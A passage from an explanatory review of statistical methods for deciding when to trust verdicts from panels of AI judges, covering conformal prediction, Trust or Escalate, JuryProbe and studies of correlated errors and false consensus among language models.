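Labelled data can also be used to produce a shortlist of answers. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, do this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that returns a set of answers and controls how often the set contains the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds. The method, called Conformal Social Choice, works as follows for any one round:

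1. Each model states a probability for every option, and the method averages them.
2. For each of *n* labelled questions, it calculates a score equal to one minus the average probability of the right option. A high score means that the panel thought the right answer unlikely.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the cutoff *q*. Here *α* is the acceptable failure rate, such as 5 percent.
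4. For a new question, it keeps every option with an average probability of at least 1 − *q*.
5. If one option remains, the system gives that answer. If several remain, it sends them to a person as a shortlist, and if none remains, it asks for a full review.

With 99 labelled questions and an *α* of 5 percent, the cutoff is the 95th score. If that score is 0.7, the method keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. A new question whose top two options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.35 would go to a person.

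If the new question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being no higher than the cutoff, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the models' probabilities are badly calibrated, but the sets may then be too large to be useful. For the engineering questions in the final round, the set had to include every option with a probability of at least 0.5 percent. The average set contained 6.9 of the ten options in law, but only about one in mathematics.

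The conformal sets contained the right answer on 93.0 to 97.6 percent of questions across subjects, tests and rounds, close to the target of 95 percent. Wang and colleagues also examined how the method handled unanimous answers in the final round. The panel was unanimous on 4,020 of the 4,158 questions in the main test, and 586 of those answers were wrong. The researchers compared the conformal sets with simpler rules that send a question to a person when the panel's probabilities are not decisive enough.

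| Rule | Wrong unanimous answers flagged | Right unanimous answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than one option in the conformal set | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top probability below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
| Top probability below a tuned threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Probabilities too spread out (tuned threshold) | 80.0% | 35.1% |

Flagging reduced the error rate of unanimous answers from 14.6 percent to about 4 percent among those left unflagged, but it also sent almost a third of the correct ones to a person. A fixed threshold of 0.95 did nearly as well and flagged fewer correct answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the advantages of their method to be its guarantee and its shortlists. A shortlist doesn't help a reviewer with a true-or-false claim, though, because listing both options rules nothing out.

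The guarantee also covers only the sets overall, so single answers can be wrong more often than the guaranteed rate. Suppose a panel returns long sets that all contain the right answer on 900 of 1,000 questions, and single answers on the other 100, half of them wrong. The sets still contain the right answer 95 percent of the time. Something like this happened in law, where, judging by the reported percentages, the method let through only 18 unanimous answers in the final round, 4 of them wrong.

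The guarantee also applies to a round chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues tested another system that stops as soon as one option remains. Its answers before the final round were 90.0 to 96.8 percent accurate, depending on the subject. The guarantee doesn't cover these answers, because each round is another chance for a wrong answer to be the only one left.

### A guarantee for the verdicts a judge gives

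Editors mostly want to limit the error rate among the claims they print. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a method for guaranteeing this type of limit when AI judges choose the better of two answers. The user sets a target, such as 85 percent agreement with people, and an acceptable chance of missing it, such as 10 percent. The method then finds how confident the judge must be for its verdict to count.

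The procedure starts with a very strict confidence threshold and examines the labelled cases that meet it. Using the same reasoning that leads to 59 claims, it calculates the highest error rate still reasonably compatible with those cases. If that rate is within the target, it tests a slightly lower threshold. It continues until a threshold fails, then uses the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed and the search stops at the first failure, testing many thresholds doesn't increase the chance of one passing by luck.

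To measure confidence, Jung and colleagues ask the judge the same question up to five times, each time with different examples of people's choices, and average its probabilities. For GPT-4, this halved the gap between confidence and accuracy. To save money, they start with a cheap model and pass a case to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4, only if the previous model isn't confident enough.

The method was tested on conversations with chatbots. In each of several trials, 500 labelled cases were drawn at random and the results were checked on the rest. The target was 85 percent agreement with people.

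| How the threshold was chosen | Coverage | Trials that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the labelled cases | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| *Trust or Escalate* | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The middle row shows the method many people would use with a labelled test set, and it failed almost half the time. A threshold that only just meets the target on the labelled cases leaves no margin for chance differences between those cases and new ones. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones would have the same problem.

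The guarantee concerns agreement with people, not truth. For questions of taste, there may be no better target, and the judges did abstain more often when people disagreed with one another. To limit the share of printed claims that are false, the editors would have to use the same calculation with verified facts about drugs in place of people's preferences.

Both this guarantee and the conformal one assume that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild departure from this assumption by setting thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others, with all the conversations drawn from the same collection. The method still met each target in more than 90 percent of trials, but coverage at the 85 percent target fell to 55.4 percent.

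The editors could face a much larger change if they set their threshold on well-known drugs and then apply it to drugs approved after the models' training. The judges may be just as confident about the new drugs but much less accurate. Suppose the panel's printed claims are wrong 2 percent of the time for old drugs and 20 percent for new ones. If new drugs come to make up a quarter of the printed claims, the overall error rate rises from 2 to 6.5 percent, and the editors could not detect the increase from the votes.

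### Judges who abstain

Individual judges can abstain too, not only the panel as a whole. Condorcet's theorem doesn't allow for this, so Karge proves a version that does. Each judge has a fixed but initially unknown chance *p* of being right. It answers a series of practice questions and is told after each one whether it was right. It then votes on the final question only if it is confident enough that its *p* is above one half.

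A judge that starts with no idea of its accuracy and gets three of five practice questions right should be about 66 percent confident that it is better than chance. It would vote if the required confidence were 50 percent but not if it were 75 percent. The majority of those who vote then decides. If *T* is the number of questions including the final one, and judge *i* has probability *v<sub>i</sub>* of voting, the chance that the majority is right is at least

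1 − exp(−(Σ(2*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1)*v<sub>i</sub>*)² / (2Σ((*T* − 1)(2*p<sub>i</sub>* − 1)² + 4)))

The majority becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows, provided that the judges' average accuracy stays above one half by some fixed amount and every competent judge has at least some minimum chance of voting.

One of Karge's simulations has 50 judges, half of them right 75 percent of the time and half only 35 percent. With 19 practice questions and a required confidence of 50 percent, nearly all the good judges vote and about nine in ten of the bad ones abstain. The majority is then right about 99 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent if everyone votes. The formula guarantees a majority accuracy of only 17 percent here, so it is little help in setting a threshold. If the required confidence is too high, even good judges abstain and the panel does worse.

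Karge tested the idea only in simulations, not on language models. The theorem assumes that judges err independently, and its judges abstain because of their overall record, not because a particular claim is hard. It therefore supports removing judges who haven't shown they are better than chance, but it doesn't support trusting the rest on every claim.

### Checking agreed claims against a source

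When all the judges agree on a false claim, a process that sends only disputed claims to a reviewer will miss it. A grounded check can catch the error because it tests the claim against a source document instead of the judges' memory. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studies when a panel's agreement needs such a check.

Zhou and Lin took true claims from FEVER, a collection of claims with supporting evidence, and made false versions by changing a number or a name. Three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, accepted or rejected each claim from memory. Zhou and Lin then gave the models the same claims with a trusted source.

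This analysis covers only the false claims that GPT-4o could recognise, to exclude claims that were too obscure. All three judges accepted 34 of the 214 claims with a changed number, about three times the number expected from independent errors, and 9 of the 286 claims with a changed name, about 18 times the expected number. When given the source, the judges did not unanimously accept any of these claims.

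An error made by changing one word in a true claim is easy to spot by checking a source, so Zhou and Lin also used 190 false scientific claims that other researchers had written. The judges unanimously accepted 10 of them from memory and none after reading the relevant abstract. The judges' remaining errors were still correlated, though less than before. A panel of larger models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, did no better from memory, unanimously accepting 21 of the 190.

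JuryProbe uses labelled false claims to decide whether a panel's agreement is safe to use without a source. It flags the panel as high-risk if all three of these conditions hold:

- The average correlation between the judges' mistaken acceptances is above 0.15.
- The judges unanimously accept false claims more than 1.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.
- A statistical test gives less than a 5 percent chance of seeing so many unanimous errors if the judges were independent.

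If the panel is flagged, every claim that a majority accepted goes back to the same judges with a source, and the panel asserts it only if a majority accepts it again. Claims the majority rejected the first time stay rejected. If the panel isn't flagged, its first verdict stands.

The table compares how this rule and others perform on claims with changed numbers. Each trial had 150 true claims and 150 false ones. The last column shows how many times a judge had to read a source.

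| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Readings of a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority from memory | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Unanimity from memory | 20.1% | 27.3% | 0 |
| Check only claims on which judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| JuryProbe | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Check every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

Requiring unanimity instead of a majority halved the number of false claims accepted, but also the number of true ones. About 58 percent of accepted claims were true under either rule, so the stricter threshold did not improve reliability. It did help on claims with changed names, where it raised the share of accepted claims that were true from 84 to 92 percent. Checking only disputed claims let through every false claim that the judges agreed was true.

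JuryProbe checks only the claims that the judges accepted. It removed the false acceptances with about half as many readings as checking everything, but it never recovers the 42 percent of true claims that the judges wrongly rejected from memory. The readings cost very little, and the main expense is finding a trustworthy source. By the figures in the table, checking only the accepted claims is better value than checking everything if finding a source costs more than about 0.4 times the value of accepting a true claim.

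Once a panel is flagged, JuryProbe does the same thing as a simple rule of checking every accepted claim, so its diagnosis is useful only when it shows that checks aren't needed. This happened in all ten trials with self-contradictory claims, which the judges rarely accepted from memory. Skipping the checks saved about 85 source lookups per 300 claims and raised the share of false claims accepted only from 0.9 to 1.3 percent. When the judges were given a source for every one of these claims, they accepted 13.8 percent of the false ones. A source can confirm the facts in a claim without revealing that its logic is faulty.

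The quality of the source also matters. When Zhou and Lin replaced the trusted sources for the scientific claims with the top three results of a basic keyword search, the panel accepted 2.1 percent of the false claims, compared with 21.1 percent when it worked from memory. But the share of true claims it accepted fell from 59.5 to 32.6 percent, because the search often missed the relevant evidence. Editors with a poor search tool would print few false claims but leave out many real interactions.

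JuryProbe offers no formal guarantee, and a panel that passes its test can become unsafe when the claims change. Zhou and Lin took panels that had passed when the false claims were self-contradictory, then gradually replaced those claims with ones containing changed numbers. After all were replaced, the panels accepted 42.9 percent of the false claims. A new test with 95 true and 95 false claims caught the problem in nine of ten trials when only a tenth of the false claims had been replaced. When the replacements were claims with changed names or false scientific claims, the test caught the same amount of change in only three or four of ten trials.

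Zhou and Lin also haven't established when agreement on naturally written claims is safe to accept without a source. On the three sets of such claims they tried, JuryProbe flagged the panel in at least eight of every ten trials.

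## Experiments on whether models make the same mistakes

Zhou and Lin's three judges accepted the same false claims far more often than independent judges would have. Other studies of shared mistakes, using larger panels, seem to reach conflicting conclusions. Kohli found that a vote among nine models was little or no better than the best of the nine. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that agreement among four models picked out correct solutions at least as well as verifiers, which are models trained specifically to score solutions.

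### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. In the main test, each judge classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

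Kohli then measured the correlation *φ* between the errors of every two judges. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The average was 0.391. For a panel of *k* judges, a formula from survey statistics converts this average into the effective number of votes:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. It is based on how much the share of wrong votes varies from item to item. In a large panel of independent judges, mistakes average out and the share stays nearly constant, but correlated mistakes don't average out. The share of wrong votes among Kohli's nine judges therefore varied about as much as it would among two independent judges. As the panel grows, the result approaches 1/*φ*, or 2.56, so adding more similar judges would never produce three effective votes.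 Panels of five had 1.96 effective votes on average.

All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on fewer than one. The nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 90.9 percent of those answers were right. On the other items, 63.1 percent of the majority answers were right. Independent judges would have been right on more than 99.9 percent of their unanimous answers.

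Some of the shared errors are debatable, because on 22 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no answer had the support of half the people who labelled the item. But the correlation was just as strong on RewardBench, a test with clearer answers in which judges choose the better of two chatbot responses. The majority was right 92.7 percent of the time on that test, and the panel had 1.99 effective votes.

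Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the instructions, reordering the labels and adding randomness made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the majority's accuracy from 72.0 to 69.2 percent. Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.603.

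More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes didn't help much either. The table compares majority voting with the Dawid–Skene method, which needs no labels, and with a vote weighted by each judge's accuracy on labelled data. The last column gives Kohli's estimate for independent judges with the same patterns of error on items of similar difficulty.

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Weighted vote | Best judge | If independent |
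|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main set | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

These two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority vote and the estimate for independent judges. A third method, which set the weights from the correlations, reached 94.1 percent on RewardBench but fell to 86.2 percent on the explanations. Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote from such a panel. But Kohli tried only three methods, too few to support that conclusion. On other tasks, the Ising model of Balasubramanian and colleagues improved on a weighted vote by 7 to 10 points.

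The best judge also differed between tasks, with Qwen3-32B best on the main set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 best on RewardBench. Someone who had picked Claude for its RewardBench score would have been right on only 68.3 percent of the main set, less often than the majority vote.

### A ceiling set by the questions every model gets wrong

The all-wrong rate limits the accuracy of any vote. A majority vote always returns an answer that some member gave, so it is wrong whenever every member is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, applies this argument to every rule that selects a member's answer, including weighted votes and routers, which choose one model for each question. If the all-wrong rate is *β*, no such rule can have an accuracy above 1 − *β*. This limit doesn't apply to a model that reads the members' answers and writes a new one.

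A selection rule can therefore gain at most the share of questions that the best model gets wrong, minus *β*, over the best model's score. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model got 83.6 percent right, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. Even a perfect selection rule would therefore gain only 11.2 percentage points. Because 17 is a small count, the true all-wrong rate could plausibly be from 3.0 to 8.1 percent.

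Reaching the ceiling would require knowing which model to trust on each question. Chen tested four routers, which pick a model for each question, on an easier mix of tests. For 96.7 percent of the questions in that mix, at least one of 15 models was right. The best router scored 90.6 percent on questions held back for testing, compared with 90.1 percent for the best single model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

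The correlation between pairs of judges doesn't determine the all-wrong rate. Chen proves this with an example of three judges, adapted in the following table to four true-or-false claims.

| Claim | Judges who are wrong in panel A | Judges who are wrong in panel B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1 |

In both panels, each judge is wrong on two of the four claims, and any two judges are both wrong on exactly one. Independent judges would do the same on average, so *φ* is 0 and Kohli's formula gives three effective votes for each panel. But the majority is right on only one claim in panel A and on three in panel B. Each panel is unanimous only on claim 1, where panel A is right and panel B has a false consensus. To measure false consensus, the editors would have to count the claims that every judge gets wrong, which requires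 labelled data.

Chen also found that pairwise correlations can understate how often all the models fail together. A statistical model fitted to the accuracy of each of the 67 models and the correlation of every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3 percent of the mathematics problems, but the actual figure was 5.2 percent. In a simpler version of the calculation, the actual rate matched the prediction for two models but was about 2.5 times the prediction for all 67. Chen's explanation is that every model gets the same few questions wrong, however many models there are, as with the trick questions in the paradox of unanimity.

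### Multiple choice and free answers

Chen found that for each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models was right, while the best single model was right on 84.6 percent. Guessing may account for part of this. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so a large pool of models will nearly always give at least one correct answer. Lucky guesses raise the share of questions that at least one model gets right, but they don't help a vote among the models to produce the correct answer.

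Chen then removed the options and had 18 models answer in their own words. Five AI judges compared each answer with the reference answer. The models all failed the same 10 of the 79 questions for which Chen had complete results, or 12.7 percent. That share rose to 24.1 percent when all five judges had to mark an answer correct for it to count, and fell to 3.8 percent when one judge was enough. Among 11 models that took both versions, average accuracy fell from 66 percent with the options to 51 percent without them.

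The change of format probably explains most of the increase, but some of it may be due to using 18 models instead of 52, because removing models from a pool can only raise its all-wrong rate.

### When two models accept the same false claim

For a panel of two, the error rates and the correlation are enough to calculate how often both judges accept a false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this event false agreement. If the judges accept shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of false claims, and *φ* is the correlation between those errors, the rate of false agreement is

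*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *φ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))

The product *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> is the rate at which both judges would accept a false claim if their errors were independent, and the rest is the effect of correlation. If one judge accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent, both would accept 0.5 percent of false claims if their errors were independent. The maximum is 5 percent, reached when the weaker judge also accepts every false claim that the better judge accepts.

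The formula also helps interpret the evidence that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Chen, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same provider. Gorbett and colleagues also cite *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) for the link between capability and correlated errors.

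Capable models can have more correlated errors and still agree on fewer false claims, because they make fewer mistakes. Suppose two weak judges each accept 30 percent of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. They both accept 15.3 percent of false claims. Two stronger judges who each accept 10 percent, with a correlation of 0.6, both accept only 6.4 percent. But when one weak judge accepts a false claim, the other also accepts it 51 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for the stronger judges. Agreement between the stronger judges is therefore more trustworthy, even though each catches a smaller share of the other's mistakes.

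### The small benefit of mixing model families

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces false agreement. They used 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters and five sets of true and false claims. For this comparison, they judged each claim with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true from false using a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

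With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. False agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent of false claims compared with 9.8 percent within families. With another type of probe, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, but false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. False agreement rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so which models were paired mattered far more than whether they shared a family.

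The formula shows why the benefit is small. If two judges each accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each judge's error rate to 15 percent reduces that share to 6.8 percent. The editors could lose more by adding a less accurate judge than they gain from its independence.

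### Finding shared errors without labelled data

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove that some false agreement exists without knowing which claims are true. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, so that exactly one of the two is true. They then ask each judge about the two claims separately. A judge that accepts both must have accepted a false claim. If two judges each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

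Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions prove that at least 6 percent of the false claims fooled both judges, while the actual figure is 10 percent. In the other 4 pairs, at least one judge accepted only the false claim, so its answers look just like those of a judge that is right.

Some models tended to answer "yes" to almost everything, so Gorbett and colleagues required more confidence before counting an answer as acceptance. Even after this correction, typically 8 to 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false on three of the data sets. The contradictions alone proved that at least 2 to 11 percent was false.

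The editors could ask each judge separately whether grapefruit juice raises the drug's level and whether it leaves the level the same or lower. If every judge accepted both claims, the editors would have proof that the whole panel shared an error. A low rate of contradiction would not rule out shared errors, because consistent judges can hold the same false belief. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels, no one can rule out that all the agreed answers are false. The test also works only if the two claims are worded so that they cannot both be true, since otherwise accepting both would not be a mistake.

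For open models, reviewers can use internal activity to decide which agreed claims to check first. Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that two probes both accepted and ranked them by how close the less confident probe came to rejecting each one. About 23 percent of the tenth closest to rejection were false, compared with 10 percent of all the agreed claims. Once the probes are trained, this ranking needs no new labels.

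### Evidence that agreement can beat trained verifiers

The most favorable results come from *LLMs as a Jury*. Liu used a panel of four models: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen wrote twelve solutions to each problem, and the other three models each solved it without seeing them. Liu then selected the Qwen solution whose answer matched the most answers from the other three, breaking ties in favor of Qwen's most common answer. For comparison, four trained verifiers scored the same twelve solutions. AIME is a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year.

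| How the solution was chosen | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the twelve answers | 95.2% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Best of the four trained verifiers | 95.6% | 56.7% | 36.7% | 32.3% |
| Agreement with the panel | 96.6% | 56.7% | 40.0% | 35.9% |
| Perfect choice | 98.6% | 56.7% | 43.3% | 53.0% |

The panel beat or tied the best verifier on every test, and no single verifier did as well across all four. Most of the panel's leads were small. On MATH-500 and GPQA, they could be due to chance, and on AIME 2025 the lead was one problem. But the panel needed no training or labelled data, and it also worked in science, where verifiers trained on mathematics did poorly.

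Liu also derived a law that predicts a panel's accuracy from its average accuracy *a*, its error correlation *φ*, and the chance *s* that a model that is wrong gives a particular tempting answer. The law works as follows:

1. Each question has its own chance of a correct answer, drawn from a distribution with average *a*. The more this chance varies between questions, the higher the correlation *φ*.
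2. Each model answers independently with that chance of being right.
3. A model that is wrong gives the tempting answer with probability *s*. Otherwise it gives a wrong answer that no other model gives.

With *c* = 1/*φ* − 1, the chance that all *k* models give the same wrong answer is

*s<sup>k</sup>* × [(1 − *a*)*c* / *c*] × [((1 − *a*)*c* + 1) / (*c* + 1)] × … × [((1 − *a*)*c* + *k* − 1) / (*c* + *k* − 1)]

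Everything after *s<sup>k</sup>* is the probability that all the judges are wrong. Suppose the editors' five judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.25, so that *c* is 3. They would all be wrong on 1.6 percent of questions, compared with 0.03 percent if they were independent. On true-or-false claims, all wrong verdicts are the same, so *s* is 1 and the judges reach a false consensus on the full 1.6 percent. Unanimous verdicts are then right 96.8 percent of the time. If the judges answer open questions instead, and only half of their wrong answers are the tempting one, false consensus falls to 0.05 percent and unanimous answers are right 99.9 percent of the time.

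Liu used seven benchmarks to test a version of the law that allows several tempting answers. Its predictions of the panel's accuracy were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points. The largest error was on AIME 2025, where it predicted 53.1 percent and the panel scored 43.3 percent. The law's inputs come from labelled data, so editors would need such data for each new kind of claim. Liu estimates that a few hundred problems are enough.

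The figures for MMLU-Pro and GPQA need checking. The panel, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 45.8 percent on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In Chen's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 85 percent on 200 questions from the same test. Liu says GPQA answers were marked by matching the letter of the chosen option, but the worked examples have free-text answers. Problems with the format or marking may have lowered accuracy on both tests and inflated the number of shared errors.

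### Why the studies reach different conclusions

The amount of error correlation doesn't explain the conflict. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 between models from different families, which is higher than Kohli's 0.391. By Kohli's formula, Liu's four models were equivalent to only about 1.7 independent votes.

A more important difference is that Liu compared the panel with repeated answers from one model and with trained verifiers, while Kohli compared it with its own best member. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest member when the members are very unequal. On AIME 2024, removing Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised the vote's accuracy from 70 to 77 percent, which suggests that weaker members were outvoting stronger ones.

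*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions written for the study and checked by legal experts. The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, well above the average model but below the best one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the choice of baseline determines whether voting appears to help. The table lists this result alongside Kohli's main test and a programming test by Liu, in which programs counted as agreeing if they produced the same outputs.

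| Panel | Weakest member | Average member | Vote | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges, sentence pairs | 64.4% | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Fifteen models, Colombian law | 57.7% | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Four models, programming | 81.1% | not reported | 90.9% | 93.3% |

The vote on Colombian law was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the vote would have been right about 99 percent of the time. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote often went to a wrong answer.

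Manrique and colleagues conclude that greater reliability must come from better models or from giving them legal sources, not from consensus. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that giving very unequal models equal votes is a poor way to choose an answer. They didn't test a smaller panel of the strongest models, or whether unanimous answers were more reliable than other answers. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. One depended on a document the models hadn't received, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

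Voting among different models helps more when the models are similar in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On the harder test, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the panel's best member. Chen then used six models with accuracies between 74 and 86.5 percent, and a vote among three of these beat a vote among three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

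Panels can look better or worse on open questions, depending on what is measured. Chen found more questions that every model got wrong when the models had to write their own answers. Liu found that four models seldom agreed on a wrong answer to an open mathematics problem, with a false consensus on only 0.4 percent of MATH-500. Both can be true because models that are all wrong may give different wrong answers. The share of questions that every model gets wrong limits how often a vote can be right, but a unanimous verdict is misleading only when the models give the same wrong answer. In Kohli's main test, which had three possible answers, there were 51 items that every judge got wrong, and the judges reached a false consensus on 29 of them.

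There is only one way to be wrong about a true-or-false claim, so the two rates are equal. The editors might therefore learn more by asking how much grapefruit juice raises or lowers the drug's level than by asking whether an interaction exists. Models that are guessing would be more likely to give different answers, a sign that the editors shouldn't print the claim. This would help less if the models had all learned the same wrong figure. The editors would also probably have to leave out more claims.

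Kohli, Chen, and Manrique and colleagues mainly ask whether voting chooses better answers than the best model, whereas the editors need to decide when to withhold an answer. A panel can help with that decision even if it doesn't beat the best model, because unanimous answers were more accurate than the rest in both studies that measured this.

| Panel and task | Accuracy on all questions | Share of questions with a unanimous answer | Accuracy when unanimous |
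|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 72.0% | 31.9% | 90.9% |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, olympiad problems | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, programming | 90.9% | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| *LLMs as a Jury*, GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

If the editors print only unanimous verdicts, the best judge always agrees with the panel, so it doesn't matter whether that judge would beat a majority vote. The other judges affect only which claims the editors print. If the editors required 95 percent accuracy, they could print unanimous answers on MATH-500 but not on the sentence pairs, the olympiad problems or GPQA. The programming result is just above that threshold, with 7 failures among 147 unanimous answers, but the editors would need about 260 answers with no more than 7 failures to be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below 5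 percent. Liu's panel was also right on all 16 of its unanimous answers to the AIME problems, but a panel with a true error rate of 17 percent would have a 5 percent chance of doing the same.

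## Experiments on verdicts that change with repetition, wording, pressure and discussion

Counting how often judges agree assumes that each judge's verdict is fixed, but a language model might have answered differently a moment later. Suppose each of the editors' five judges returns "true" for the grapefruit claim 80 percent of the time, and the editors print any claim that gets at least four votes. After a single round of voting, they would print the claim 74 percent of the time. Two rounds held a minute apart would lead to different decisions 39 percent of the time.

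The editors collect an elicited belief from each judge, meaning a probability or opinion that the model states when asked, which may not match how it acts. If the stated belief reflects a lasting internal state, the editors can treat changes in the answer as noise and average them out. If it doesn't, the average describes only how the model responds to one prompt.

### What would count as a belief

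*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief. The paper focuses on internal states because the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work well on models. An economist can learn which of two events someone thinks is more likely by asking them to pick one and paying them a dollar if it happens, but a model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. But researchers with access to a model can read and alter every number in its computation, which nobody can do with a brain.

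| Requirement | What it demands | How a state could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state marks most claims correctly on subjects the model should know | The model answers well, but the state looks the same for true and false claims |
| Coherence | The state roughly obeys logic and probability, and rewording a claim doesn't change it | It marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as false |
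| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works across subjects | The method works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Researchers reverse the state and the answers stay the same |

A state can meet each requirement to varying degrees, and no single requirement is enough. Other researchers' probes had told true sentences from false ones with high accuracy, but the sentences used contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently found some feature that coincided with truth in the original sentences.

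Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also last. People mostly keep their beliefs from day to day and change them in fairly predictable ways when they learn something. A standard language model carries no memory from one conversation to the next. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires even people to be consistent over time.

A model could meet all four requirements and still change its verdict. With fixed weights and identical input, its internal state after reading a claim is nearly the same every time. The variation mostly comes afterwards, when the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. It can grow during long reasoning, because each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next. The editors can't examine the internal states of most commercial models, so they have to study how the verdicts change.

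### Asking the same question again

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, chose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The flip rate, which is the share of runs that went against a model's most common verdict, averaged 13.6 percent but varied widely between questions. The median was only 4 percent for one model and 6 percent for the other, and each model gave the same verdict every time on at least eight questions. But each also had eight questions with flip rates above 20 percent.

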